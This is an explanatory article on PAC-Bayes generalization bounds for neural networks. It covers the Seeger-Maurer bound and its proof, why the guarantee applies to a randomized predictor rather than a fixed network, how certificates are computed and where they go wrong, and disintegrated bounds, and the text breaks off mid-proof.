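# PAC-Bayes guarantees for neural networks: what a bound on a distribution over weights says about the single network that is deployed

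## What a PAC-Bayes bound promises, and about which predictor

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on the error a trained predictor will make on new data. Anyone with the training data can compute this limit without a separate test set. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions over predictors that every bound compares, one fixed before the data arrive and one chosen afterwards.

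Researchers value PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks because most older bounds on these networks' error exceed 100 percent, which makes them useless. But a PAC-Bayes bound covers a predictor that draws new random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes) for each prediction, while deployed networks almost always have one fixed set of weights. How much of the guarantee still applies to a fixed network depends on where the randomness enters the theorem.

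PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) applied PAC methods to a Bayesian technique, and *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) bounded the error of a predictor picked at random from a set of candidates. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended this to any distribution over the candidates. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Seeger, 2002) used a sharper form for error rates, which Seeger had proved with John Langford. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), first circulated in 2004, tightened it again. The result is the Seeger-Maurer bound, and *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) still starts from it.

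### The setting, and why a trained network is a problem

A training sample S consists of n examples, each an input with its correct answer. The examples come independently from an unknown probability distribution D, and the new data the predictor will be used on come from the same distribution. The theorem makes no other assumption about the data.

A loss function assigns each answer a number between 0 and 1. The 0-1 loss assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The risk R(w) of a network with weights w is its expected loss on a new example from D, so with the 0-1 loss it is the network's true error rate. We can't compute R(w) because we don't know D, but we can compute the empirical risk r̂(w), which is the average loss on the n training examples.

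For a network that someone fixed before seeing the data, the two numbers are close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R(w) \le \hat r(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here δ is the allowed chance of drawing a sample for which the inequality fails, and the user sets it, say to 0.05. The inequality does not cover a trained network, because training searches for weights with low empirical risk. The weights it finds therefore depend on the sample, and their empirical risk tends to underestimate their true risk.

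The classical repair is to require the inequality to hold for every candidate at once. With M candidates, the union bound does this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) works through two cases. In the first, with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best empirical risk of 26 percent, the limit on the error rate is 32.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is useful. The second is a small network for images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 100 hidden units and weights that can only be −1 or +1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, the formula gives a limit of about 5.9, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, which looks like a slip, but that limit would be uninformative too.) With real-valued weights, M is infinite and the method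 gives no bound.

### Two distributions over weights

PAC-Bayes replaces the count of candidates with a comparison of two distributions over weights. The user fixes the prior P without looking at the data used to compute the bound. P is often a Gaussian in which each weight varies independently around a starting value. The user chooses the learned distribution Q after seeing the data, and Q is usually centered on weights that fit the sample well.

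Q defines the randomized predictor, also called the Gibbs predictor, which draws new weights from Q for each input and answers with the network that has those weights. Seeger stresses that the draws for different test inputs are independent. The predictor's risk R(Q) is the average risk of networks drawn from Q, and its empirical risk r̂(Q) is the average of their empirical risks.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P:

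$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

where q and p are the two densities. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm cousin of the bit. Maurer interprets it as the information gained in specializing from P to Q, information that normally comes out of the sample.

Suppose every weight vector in a set U does well on the sample, and let Q be the prior P restricted to U and rescaled. Then KL(Q||P) equals ln(1/P(U)). If one draw in a million from the prior lands in U, the divergence is 13.8 nats, however many networks U contains. McAllester's 1998 theorem treated this case.

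### The bound

The Seeger-Maurer bound reads as follows. Fix a prior P, a confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1, and a sample size n of at least 8. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every distribution Q satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The small kl on the left is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with bias p and one with bias q:

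$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q) = p\,\big(\ln p - \ln q\big) + (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big).$$

It measures how badly a coin with probability q of heads fits a run of tosses in which a fraction p came up heads. Here p is the randomized predictor's empirical risk, r̂(Q), and q is its true risk, R(Q). Everything on the right side is known, and so is r̂(Q), at least in principle, so R(Q) is the only unknown. Its upper bound is the largest value that keeps the left side no greater than the right, which a computer can find with a one-dimensional search.

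In an invented example with 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a divergence of 500 nats and an empirical risk of 5 percent, the logarithm adds 8.3 nats, so the right side is 0.0508. The largest risk that satisfies the inequality is then 15.0 percent. A cruder but more familiar form of the bound, derived from Pinsker's inequality, kl(p||q) ≥ 2(p − q)², limits the risk to the empirical risk plus a square root, which here gives 20.9 percent. The difference matters more as the empirical risk falls. At an empirical risk of zero, the coin form gives 5.0 percent and the square-root form 15.9 percent. Alquier notes that the gap between empirical and true risk shrinks like one over the square root of n in most cases, but like one over n when the training error is zero, if the inequality used can exploit it.

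The order of the quantifiers lets a user choose Q after seeing the sample. P is fixed before the sample is drawn, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the inequality holds for all Q simultaneously. Equivalently, as Seeger puts it, the probability that the bound fails for any Q at all is at most δ. A user can therefore try a thousand learned distributions, or run an optimizer that minimizes the bound itself, and report the best result without weakening the guarantee. If the order were reversed, so that the samples for which the inequality holds could differ for each Q, the theorem would cover only distributions chosen in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality already covers those.

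The prior P cannot be chosen this freely. Someone who tries ten priors and reports the best must account for the search, for instance by running each bound with δ/10, which adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the complexity term. δ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not a probability over the weights. Once the sample is drawn, the inequality either holds for it or does not.

### Where the bound comes from

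The derivation takes five short steps, and it shows exactly where the average over weights gets in.

Begin with one fixed weight vector w and the 0-1 loss. The number of training errors k then follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success chance R(w). The quantity to control is the exponential of n times the divergence between the observed and the true error rate. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) writes out its expected value. The unknown risk cancels from every term, and what remains depends on n alone:

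$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w)\|R(w))}\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{k^{k}\,(n-k)^{n-k}}{n^{n}}\binom{n}{k}.$$

Each term in the sum is itself a binomial probability and so at most 1, and there are n + 1 terms. That crude count matches the ln((n+1)/δ) in Seeger's 2002 statement. Maurer did better with Stirling's formula for factorials and showed that the sum is at most 2√n once n reaches 8. The result carries over to any loss between 0 and 1, because replacing each loss with a coin toss of the same mean can only increase the expectation. (When R(w) is exactly 0 or 1 the divergence is always zero and the limit holds trivially.)

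Next, average over the prior. The limit of 2√n holds for every w, so it also holds for the average over w drawn from P. Since P does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w)\|R(w))}\right] \le 2\sqrt n.$$

A prior that had peeked at the sample would break the argument here.

Then apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample satisfies

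$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w)\|R(w))}\right] \le \frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

This defines a good sample. The definition does not involve Q, so the finished bound can hold for all Q at once.

The fourth step, the change of measure, moves from P to Q. For any function h of the weights and any Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[h(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{h(w)}\right].$$

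Alquier credits the general form to Donsker and Varadhan. Setting h(w) to n times the divergence at w and inserting the previous inequality gives

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w)\|R(w))\right] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

The last step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the coin divergence is convex, the divergence between the averages r̂(Q) and R(Q) is at most the average of the divergences. Dividing by n finishes the proof.

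Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof. This method of proof cannot avoid the factor √n, since for the 0-1 loss the expectation in the opening step is at least √n whenever the risk is neither 0 nor 1. Maurer leaves open whether another method could. Linear PAC-Bayes bounds lack the resulting ln(2√n) term but contain a free parameter that the user must set before seeing the data. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) describes Maurer's bound as behaving like the linear one for all values of that parameter at once, in exchange for the extra logarithm. For 10,000 examples, ln(2√n) is 5.3 nats, which is negligible next to the KL divergence in most applications to networks.

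### Why one set of weights costs infinitely much

The definition of a good sample restricts only an average over the prior, so it allows weight vectors whose empirical risk is far from their true risk, as long as the prior gives them little probability. The divergence between empirical and true risk can be as large as ln(2√n/(δε))/n for every weight vector in a set of prior probability ε. This limit grows as ε shrinks, and there is no limit for a single weight vector of probability zero.

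The KL term reflects the same fact. Suppose Q puts all its probability on one weight vector w, so the randomized predictor is a fixed network. If P gives w positive probability, the divergence is ln(1/P(w)), as derived in the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024). This is finite, so a discrete prior is one way to certify a single network. Under a continuous prior such as a Gaussian, every weight vector has probability zero. Seeger and Maurer both define the divergence as infinite in that case, and the bound then allows any risk up to 100 percent.

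A Gaussian example shows how the cost climbs on the way there. Let P be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ in each of d weights, and let Q be a Gaussian centred at m with standard deviation s. Alquier gives the divergence, which in terms of the ratio t = s/σ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|m\|^2 + d\left[\frac{t^2-1}{2} - \ln t\right].$$

The first term penalizes moving the centre, and the bracket penalizes narrowing the spread. The bracket's penalty grows without limit as s goes to zero. The table gives this penalty alone for a network with a million weights. Its last column gives the resulting bound on risk for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, under the generous assumptions that the centre has not moved and the randomized predictor makes no training errors.

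| Width of Q relative to P (s/σ) | Cost of narrowing, in nats | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 10,361 | 64.5% |
| 0.5 | 318,147 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 million | over 99.99% |
| 0 (one fixed network) | infinite | 100% |

Making Q just ten percent narrower than the prior in every weight is enough to ruin the guarantee. A useful Q has to stay broad in most directions and concentrate its KL divergence from the prior in the few that matter.

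Widening Q tends to raise its empirical risk. A Q almost as wide as the prior consists of networks with almost random weights, which classify badly. For a loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance in weight space, Alquier shows that the empirical risk of Q exceeds that of its centre by at most Ls√d. How quickly accuracy falls as s grows depends on the network. If the centre lies in a flat region, where sizable changes to the weights barely affect the training error, s can be large and the divergence modest. In a sharp minimum, only a tiny s keeps the error low, which increases the divergence and loosens the bound.

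A Q spread over many predictors can have a better guarantee than a single predictor even when the single predictor's complexity term is finite. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, notes that this can happen with a countable list of candidates, when Q is spread over exponentially many models with similar training error. The complexity term for a group is the logarithm of one over the group's total prior probability, while the term for a single member depends on that member's much smaller probability. McAllester's examples are mixtures of decision trees. The effect is extreme for a network with millions of weights, since the set of weight vectors that fit the data may have appreciable prior probability while each vector in it has probability zero.

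### The learned distribution need not be a Bayesian posterior

PAC-Bayes papers call Q the "posterior", but Q can be any distribution, and the proof of the bound doesn't use Bayes' rule. Q therefore need not be the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the data and rescaled to total 1.

The two do meet at one point. If one asks which Q minimizes a linear PAC-Bayes bound, the answer is a Gibbs distribution, which reweights the prior by a factor that falls exponentially with the empirical risk:

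$$dQ_\lambda(w) \propto e^{-\lambda \hat r(w)}\,dP(w).$$

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ equals n, the exponential factor is the likelihood, and this Q is the Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian posterior thus minimizes one specific bound on the expected log loss, a correspondence set out in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) and restated in *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019). That loss has no upper limit in general, so the Seeger-Maurer bound, which needs losses between 0 and 1, does not apply to it. Someone who wants a low certified error rate has no reason to expect the Bayesian posterior to be the best choice.

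The bound's validity does not depend on the predictor being optimal. In Seeger's account, Bayesian assumptions about what the data are probably like guide the construction of the predictor, but the bound relies only on the PAC assumptions, that the data are drawn independently from a completely unknown distribution. If the prior is badly wrong, the divergence is large and the bound is weak but still valid. The journal version of *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) similarly describes the aim as combining an informative prior with guarantees that hold whenever the draws are independent.

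Because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for any choice of Q, it can be applied to an approximation of the Bayesian posterior. The exact posterior is intractable for most models, including the Gaussian process classifiers that Seeger studied, so practitioners replace it with something tractable. Seeger used a Gaussian as Q and computed the bound for the predictor built from it. That bound is valid however well the Gaussian approximates the exact posterior. People more easily forget that a certificate for one Q does not cover the Bayesian posterior it approximates.

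Q(w) therefore describes how often the randomized predictor uses each network, and should not be read as a degree of belief. If Q puts 30 percent of its probability on some group of networks, the predictor will use a member of that group for 30 percent of its answers. The risk of those networks, not their probability under Q, measures how good they are.

### Two averages in one number

The risk that the bound limits is an average of averages:

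$$R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{loss of network } w \text{ on } (x,y)\big].$$

R(Q) averages error first over new data and then over weights, so we can't tell from its value alone whether the error comes from certain inputs or certain networks. If R(Q) is exactly 5 percent, every network in Q might fail on the same 5 percent of inputs and be right on all others, or 95 percent of the networks might be perfect and the rest wrong on every input. A user of the randomized predictor would see the same long-run error rate in both cases.

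The difference matters to someone who draws one network and keeps it. In the first case that network is certain to have an error rate of 5 percent, while in the second it has a 19 in 20 chance of being flawless and is otherwise useless. The difference also matters to someone with one particular input, because in the first case an unlucky input gets a wrong answer every time, however often the predictor redraws its weights. The bound does not distinguish the two cases, even with more data, because a larger sample brings it closer to R(Q), which is 5 percent in both.

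Sometimes one can deploy the randomized predictor itself and keep the guarantee as it stands. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives breast cancer diagnosis as a case where this is unsuitable, because a patient needs one consistent answer, and a diagnosis that varied at random between runs would erode trust and violate medical protocols. A hospital would want a fixed network, and the obvious candidate is the one at the centre of Q, but the bound does not include that network's risk. If Q consisted of two tight clusters of good networks, the average of their weights would lie between the clusters, where Q has almost no probability. The network there could be wrong on every input without changing the bound.

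## Computing a certificate for a randomized network

To certify a randomized network, one splits the data, trains a prior on one part, and trains Q by minimizing a bound. One then estimates Q's empirical risk by sampling weights from Q, and solves the bound to get an upper bound on Q's true risk. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) describe this procedure in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* and test it on image classifiers.

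Suppose 50,000 examples are available for the bound, Q has an empirical error of 2 percent on them and a KL divergence of 2,000 nats from the prior, and δ is 0.05. The logarithm in the Seeger-Maurer bound adds 9.1 nats, so the right side is 2,009.1/50,000, or about 0.0402, and the certificate is about 8.7 percent. A KL divergence of 200 nats would give a certificate of 3.6 percent, and one of 20,000 nats would give 38.7 percent. Most of the effort in obtaining a good certificate therefore goes into keeping the divergence small without letting the empirical error grow.

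### Splitting the data and training the prior

The prior has to be close to Q but must be chosen before Q exists. A generic prior, such as a Gaussian centered on the random initial weights, is rarely close. Training data can help to place the prior better, as long as the same data are not used in the bound. The user therefore splits the sample into a prior set and a bound set. Q may depend on both sets, but the prior may depend only on the prior set. The bound uses the empirical risk on the bound set alone, and n is the number of examples in that set.

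Using some of the data to train the prior leaves a smaller n for the bound. If the user of the running example started with 100,000 examples and gave half to the prior, the split tightened the bound only if the divergence would otherwise have been above roughly 4,000 nats.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* proves that using part of the sample to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound can give a tighter bound, even when the data distribution is known. For a given learning rule and a linear bound, the best prior that doesn't depend on the sample is the average of the Qs the rule would produce over all possible samples. The paper constructs a linear classification problem with 100 training examples in which the early examples influence the weights much more than the later ones. The expected bound is above 1 with the average Q as the prior, but drops to about 0.15 when the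 prior depends on the first 24 examples and the bound is computed on the other 76.

In practice, the prior's mean comes from ordinary training on the prior set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the prior overfits easily, so they trained it with dropout, which switches off random units. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, they used half of the data for the prior. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color photographs in ten classes, they tried 50 and 70 percent, and the larger share gave tighter certificates. They used the same prior standard deviation for all weights and tried seven values between 0.005 and 0.1. Larger values made training unstable, and smaller ones kept Q from exploring the weight space.

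### Training Q on the bound

Q is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters to train. Because the weights are independent, the KL divergence is a sum of simple terms and sampling takes little computation. Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, did about as well in the 2021 experiments.

Training starts with Q equal to the prior, so the divergence is initially zero. At each step, the computer draws a standard normal number for every weight, multiplies it by that weight's current standard deviation, adds the current mean, and runs the resulting network on a batch of examples. The drawn weights depend smoothly on the means and standard deviations, so backpropagation can compute gradients with respect to both.

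The natural objective would be the bound on the error rate, but a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer as it was, so the gradient of the error rate is zero almost everywhere. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. To keep this loss between 0 and 1, they treated any probability below 0.00001 as 0.00001 and rescaled the result. Writing r̂ for the average of this loss under Q, their main objective is

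$$\left(\sqrt{\hat r + B} + \sqrt{B}\,\right)^2, \qquad B = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}.$$

A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, kl(p||q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) for p < q, is sharper than the familiar version when the true risk q is below one quarter. With the running example's numbers and the 0-1 loss, it gives a risk bound of 11.7 percent, while the familiar square-root form gives 16.2 percent. The Seeger-Maurer bound is tighter still, at 8.7 percent, but the other two have simple gradients. Because the Seeger-Maurer bound holds for every Q at once, the user can train with one of the simpler bounds and certify the result with the Seeger-Maurer bound.

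### Estimating the empirical risk and solving for the true risk

The empirical risk of Q is an average over infinitely many networks, so one has to estimate it from a finite number of draws. In 2001, Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, derived a correction for this from the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of random events strays from its mean. If r̃ is the average error over m independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ′

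$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\tilde r \,\|\, \hat r(Q)\big) \le \frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}.$$

The user solves this for the largest possible r̂(Q) and puts that value into the main bound. The total chance of failure is then at most δ + δ′. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 150,000 draws with δ′ = 0.01. With those settings, an observed error of 2 percent in the running example gives an upper limit of 2.12 percent on the empirical risk. The certificate rises from 8.7 to 8.9 percent, and its confidence falls from 95 to 94 percent. With 10,000 draws, the certificate would be 9.6 percent.

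Running 150,000 networks on 50,000 examples each would take 7.5 billion evaluations. Langford and Caruana avoided this by applying each newly drawn network to one randomly chosen training example. The same formula holds, with m as the number of these trials.

The last step inverts the kl. For an empirical risk of 2 percent, the kl is 0.0342 when the true risk is 8 percent and 0.0425 when it is 9 percent. The limit of 0.0402 lies between these values, and bisection gives a bound of 8.7 percent on the true risk within a few steps.

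### From a hundred examples to MNIST

Langford and Caruana built Q by adding noise to the weights of a trained network with two hidden units, rather than by training Q on a bound. For each weight, they searched for the amount of noise that lowered training accuracy by a fixed target while the other weights were held fixed. Adding all of this noise at once lowered accuracy too much, so they shrank it by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched the target. Weights that had little effect on accuracy received a lot of noise and so contributed little to the divergence.

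They tried this on a synthetic problem with 100 training examples and a target of 5 percentage points, and on census data (the ADULT dataset) with 200 examples and a target of 1 point. The bounds were below 100 percent, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bound then available for a fixed network. The noise also increased the error less on new data than on the training data. On the census data, it increased the error by about half a point.

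In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy applied the idea to networks with many more weights than training examples. They used gradient descent to minimize essentially the square-root form of the bound, on a version of MNIST with two classes instead of ten. Their certificates were between about 16 and 22 percent. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) reports a certificate of 2.2 percent on two-class MNIST, with a test error of 1.5 percent.

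In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy had to choose between accuracy and a good certificate on the full ten-class task. They used differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, to let their prior depend on the data. A predictor with 12 percent test error had a certificate of 21 percent, and one with 6 percent test error had a certificate of 65 percent. With the same architecture, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a test error of 2.0 percent and a certificate of 2.8 percent.

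*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* kept the mean of Q at the weights found by ordinary training, so Q is centered on the kind of network people deploy. Its data-dependent priors lowered the certificate on MNIST to 11 percent, compared with 46 percent for the best earlier published bound.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also measured the test error of the mean network and of a majority vote among 100 networks drawn from Q. The table gives their results for the objective shown above. All figures are percentages except the divergence, which is in nats per example.

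| Network | Center of prior | KL/n | Certificate | Randomized predictor | Mean network | Vote of 100 | Prior's mean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random weights | 0.1383 | 31.55 | 9.21 | 5.58 | 5.72 | 87.92 |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on 50% | 0.0010 | 2.79 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | random weights | 0.1039 | 21.65 | 5.13 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 94.78 |
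| MNIST, convolutional | trained on 50% | 0.0001 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 70% | 0.0028 | 18.06 | 14.63 | 14.69 | 14.49 | 14.90 |

With a prior centered on random weights, the mean network made half to three fifths as many errors as the randomized predictor that has the guarantee. With a trained prior, the two made almost the same number of errors, presumably because Q can stay narrow without loosening the bound much when the prior is also narrow and is centered on good weights. These are test results for particular networks and do not extend the guarantee to the mean network.

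The certificates were also useful for choosing between models. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, settings with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. The relation was clear for the randomized predictor and weaker for the mean network. But the most accurate predictor does not always have the best certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used a different objective and gave its divergence term a tenth of the usual weight. The test error of the fully connected network with a random prior fell to 2.9 percent, from the 9.2 percent in the table, but its certificate worsened to 55 percent.

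### How much of the work the prior does

A reader of the table could object that the certificate in the fourth row is essentially a test of the prior on examples held out from the prior's training. The prior's mean network has a test error of 1.04 percent before Q is trained, and the final randomized predictor has the same error. The divergence totals a few nats, less than the 9.5 nats of the logarithmic term.

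The CIFAR-10 results support the same conclusion. For the 9-layer network with a prior trained on half the data, the prior's mean network has a test error of 25.2 percent. The objective with the tightest certificate, 29.0 percent, produced a randomized predictor with a test error of 25.4 percent, so training Q did not improve on the prior. Another objective let Q move further from the prior and cut the error to 23.1 percent, but its certificate was 37.3 percent. Ordinary training on nearly all the data reached a test error of 19.5 percent.

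The objection is correct that these experiments do little to explain why large networks generalize, because the bound leaves out the data on which most of the learning took place. The certificate is still valid, since the theorem allows any prior that is independent of the bound set. A user who only needs a trustworthy number loses nothing when most of the accuracy comes from the prior, but should compare the result with a held-out test bound, which is simpler and applies to a fixed network.

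### Certificates without a trained prior

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to get useful certificates without using data to train the prior. For comparison, the best certificates from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which all used trained priors, were 1.55 percent on MNIST and 16.7 percent on CIFAR-10.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026), in *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, optimize the bound directly on the 0-1 loss instead of using cross-entropy as a surrogate for it during training. They also derive tighter explicit formulas for the certificate. Their results include the first error-rate bounds for CIFAR-10 networks obtained without a data-dependent prior.

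Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove an unnecessary part of the divergence. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying all weights into the unit by a positive number and dividing all weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling does change the weights, and therefore the divergence from the prior. Rouchouse and colleagues search for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. For a Gaussian prior centered at zero, there is a single best rescaling, and an algorithm that adjusts one unit at a time converges to it.

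This search needs no correction, even though it happens after training, because the bound covers every Q and a rescaled Q is another Q with the same predictions and the same empirical risk. In tests on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, the divergence typically fell by a factor of about four and the bound by about two, and some bounds dropped from above 100 percent to below it. The improvement is sound, but the individual values need more care. The paper describes no correction for estimating the empirical risk from samples. The CIFAR-10 experiments also varied the width of the prior across many runs, so anyone who quotes the lowest bound has to correct for that search.

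The most striking recent certificates are not valid. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports certificates of 8.8 to 9.4 percent for convolutional networks on MNIST. The bound uses all 60,000 examples and does not depend on the number of weights. The construction starts with a Dirichlet process, which is a distribution over possible data distributions. Training a network on a data distribution drawn from this process gives random weights, and the distribution of those weights is the prior P. Updating the Dirichlet process with the sample and training again gives Q. Processing two distributions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them, so KL(Q||P) is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. The argument is correct up to this point.

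Vashishtha divides the data space into 256 cells and computes the divergence between the two processes over those cells. Grouping the data this way can lower the divergence but cannot raise it, so the computed value is a lower limit, and the proof needs an upper limit. The 8.8 percent is therefore not a valid certificate. The paper notes that only the supremum over all partitions gives the exact divergence. With a single cell, the formula gives zero for any sample, so a network that had memorized random labels would receive an excellent certificate. With the smooth base distribution that the paper recommends, the value grows without limit as the cells get finer.

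### Mistakes that void a certificate

Most invalid certificates fail for simpler reasons, and many of these leave traces in the published numbers.

The worst mistake is to use a prior that depends on the bound set. This can happen without anyone openly training on that set, for instance if someone uses it to decide when to stop training the prior, or starts from a public model whose training data included it. The divergence then looks small because the prior already contains information that Q should have gained from the bound set. Comparing the error of the prior's mean network on the bound set with its error on fresh data can reveal the problem. If the prior is independent of both, the two errors should differ only by chance. If the error on the bound set is clearly lower, the prior probably depends on that set. A test error well above the certificate is an even stronger warning, but a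 test error below it does not prove that the certificate is valid.

The user can choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and the objective used for Q by looking at the certificate, without having to correct the bound. Choosing the prior's width, its dropout rate or the learning rate used to train it in this way does require a correction, because each setting gives a different prior. In the running example, a search over 1,000 priors would add ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to 2,009, which hardly matters. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues selected their runs by the certificate, including the settings of the prior, and argued in a footnote that the correction was too small to matter. For their tightest result, where the complexity term is about a dozen nats, correcting for a search over 600 priors would add roughly a tenth of a percentage point to the certificate.

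The union bound requires a list of candidate priors fixed in advance. Langford and Caruana used an infinite list of prior widths in geometric progression and gave each width a share of δ, with the shares adding up to δ. An optimizer that adjusts the prior continuously on the bound set has no such list, so the union bound cannot make its result valid. If a write-up presents the best of many prior settings without mentioning a correction, the reader should add one.

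Another mistake is to divide by the size of the whole training set when part of it was used to train the prior. A reader can detect this by recomputing the certificate from the published error, divergence and δ. For the convolutional network in the table, the formula gives about 1.6 percent with the 30,000 examples left over from prior training, but the printed value is 1.55 percent. Several other printed values are also a little too low. The printed values fit the full training set size better, although the printed training errors may also differ from those used to compute the certificates. In the cases with trained priors that are easiest to check, the discrepancy is under half a percentage point, too little to affect the comparisons.

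Leaving out the sampling error makes the certificate too low by an amount that depends on the number of draws. A report that gives neither m nor δ′ probably omits this error. A cruder mistake is to use the training error of the mean network in place of the empirical risk of Q. When Q is wide, this can greatly understate the empirical risk, as the gap between the mean network and the randomized predictor in the first row of the table suggests.

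Finally, the certified loss has to be the one the reader cares about. For the predictor in that first row, the certificate is 31.55 percent for the error rate and 20.3 percent for rescaled cross-entropy. The second figure is lower because the rescaling divided the loss by 11.5, the logarithm of 100,000. It corresponds to an average cross-entropy of 2.3 nats, which is what a network would score by assigning equal probability to all ten digits.

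## Deploying one network drawn from the distribution

The simplest way to get a fixed network from Q is to draw one set of weights and keep it. The ordinary certificate gives little information about that network. In the running example, a Q with 2 percent empirical error and a divergence of 2,000 nats had a certificate of 8.7 percent. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of draws from Q can have a risk of 87 percent or more. This limit is attainable, since the average risk is 8.7 percent if a tenth of the draws err 87 percent of the time and the rest never err. The same inequality gives a limit of 174 percent (8.7/0.05) for 95 percent of draws, which is uninformative because risk cannot exceed 100 percent.

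Measuring the drawn network's own error on the bound set helps somewhat. An intermediate step in the proof of the ordinary bound shows that the average over Q of the divergence kl(r̂(w)||R(w)) is at most 0.0402 here. By Markov's inequality, the divergence is at most 20 times that, or 0.804, for at least 95 percent of draws. If the drawn network errs on 2 percent of the bound set, its risk is then at most 60 percent. This guarantee is nontrivial, but much weaker than the ordinary bound of 8.7 percent on the average risk over Q.

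### A bound for the drawn network

A disintegrated bound does much better by applying Markov's inequality once, to the sample and the draw together. Catoni, in *PAC-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), and Blanchard and Fleuret, in *Occam's Hammer* (2007), proved early bounds of this kind. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, gave a general version. For a loss between 0 and 1 it reads as follows. Fix a prior P and a training procedure that turns each sample S into a distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S and the draw of w from Q,

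$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r(w)\,\|\,R(w)\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right].$$

Both risks are now those of the single network w. The logarithm of the density ratio at w replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over Q.

The proof is shorter than that of the ordinary bound. Multiplying any quantity by p(w)/q(w) turns its average under Q into an average under P, so

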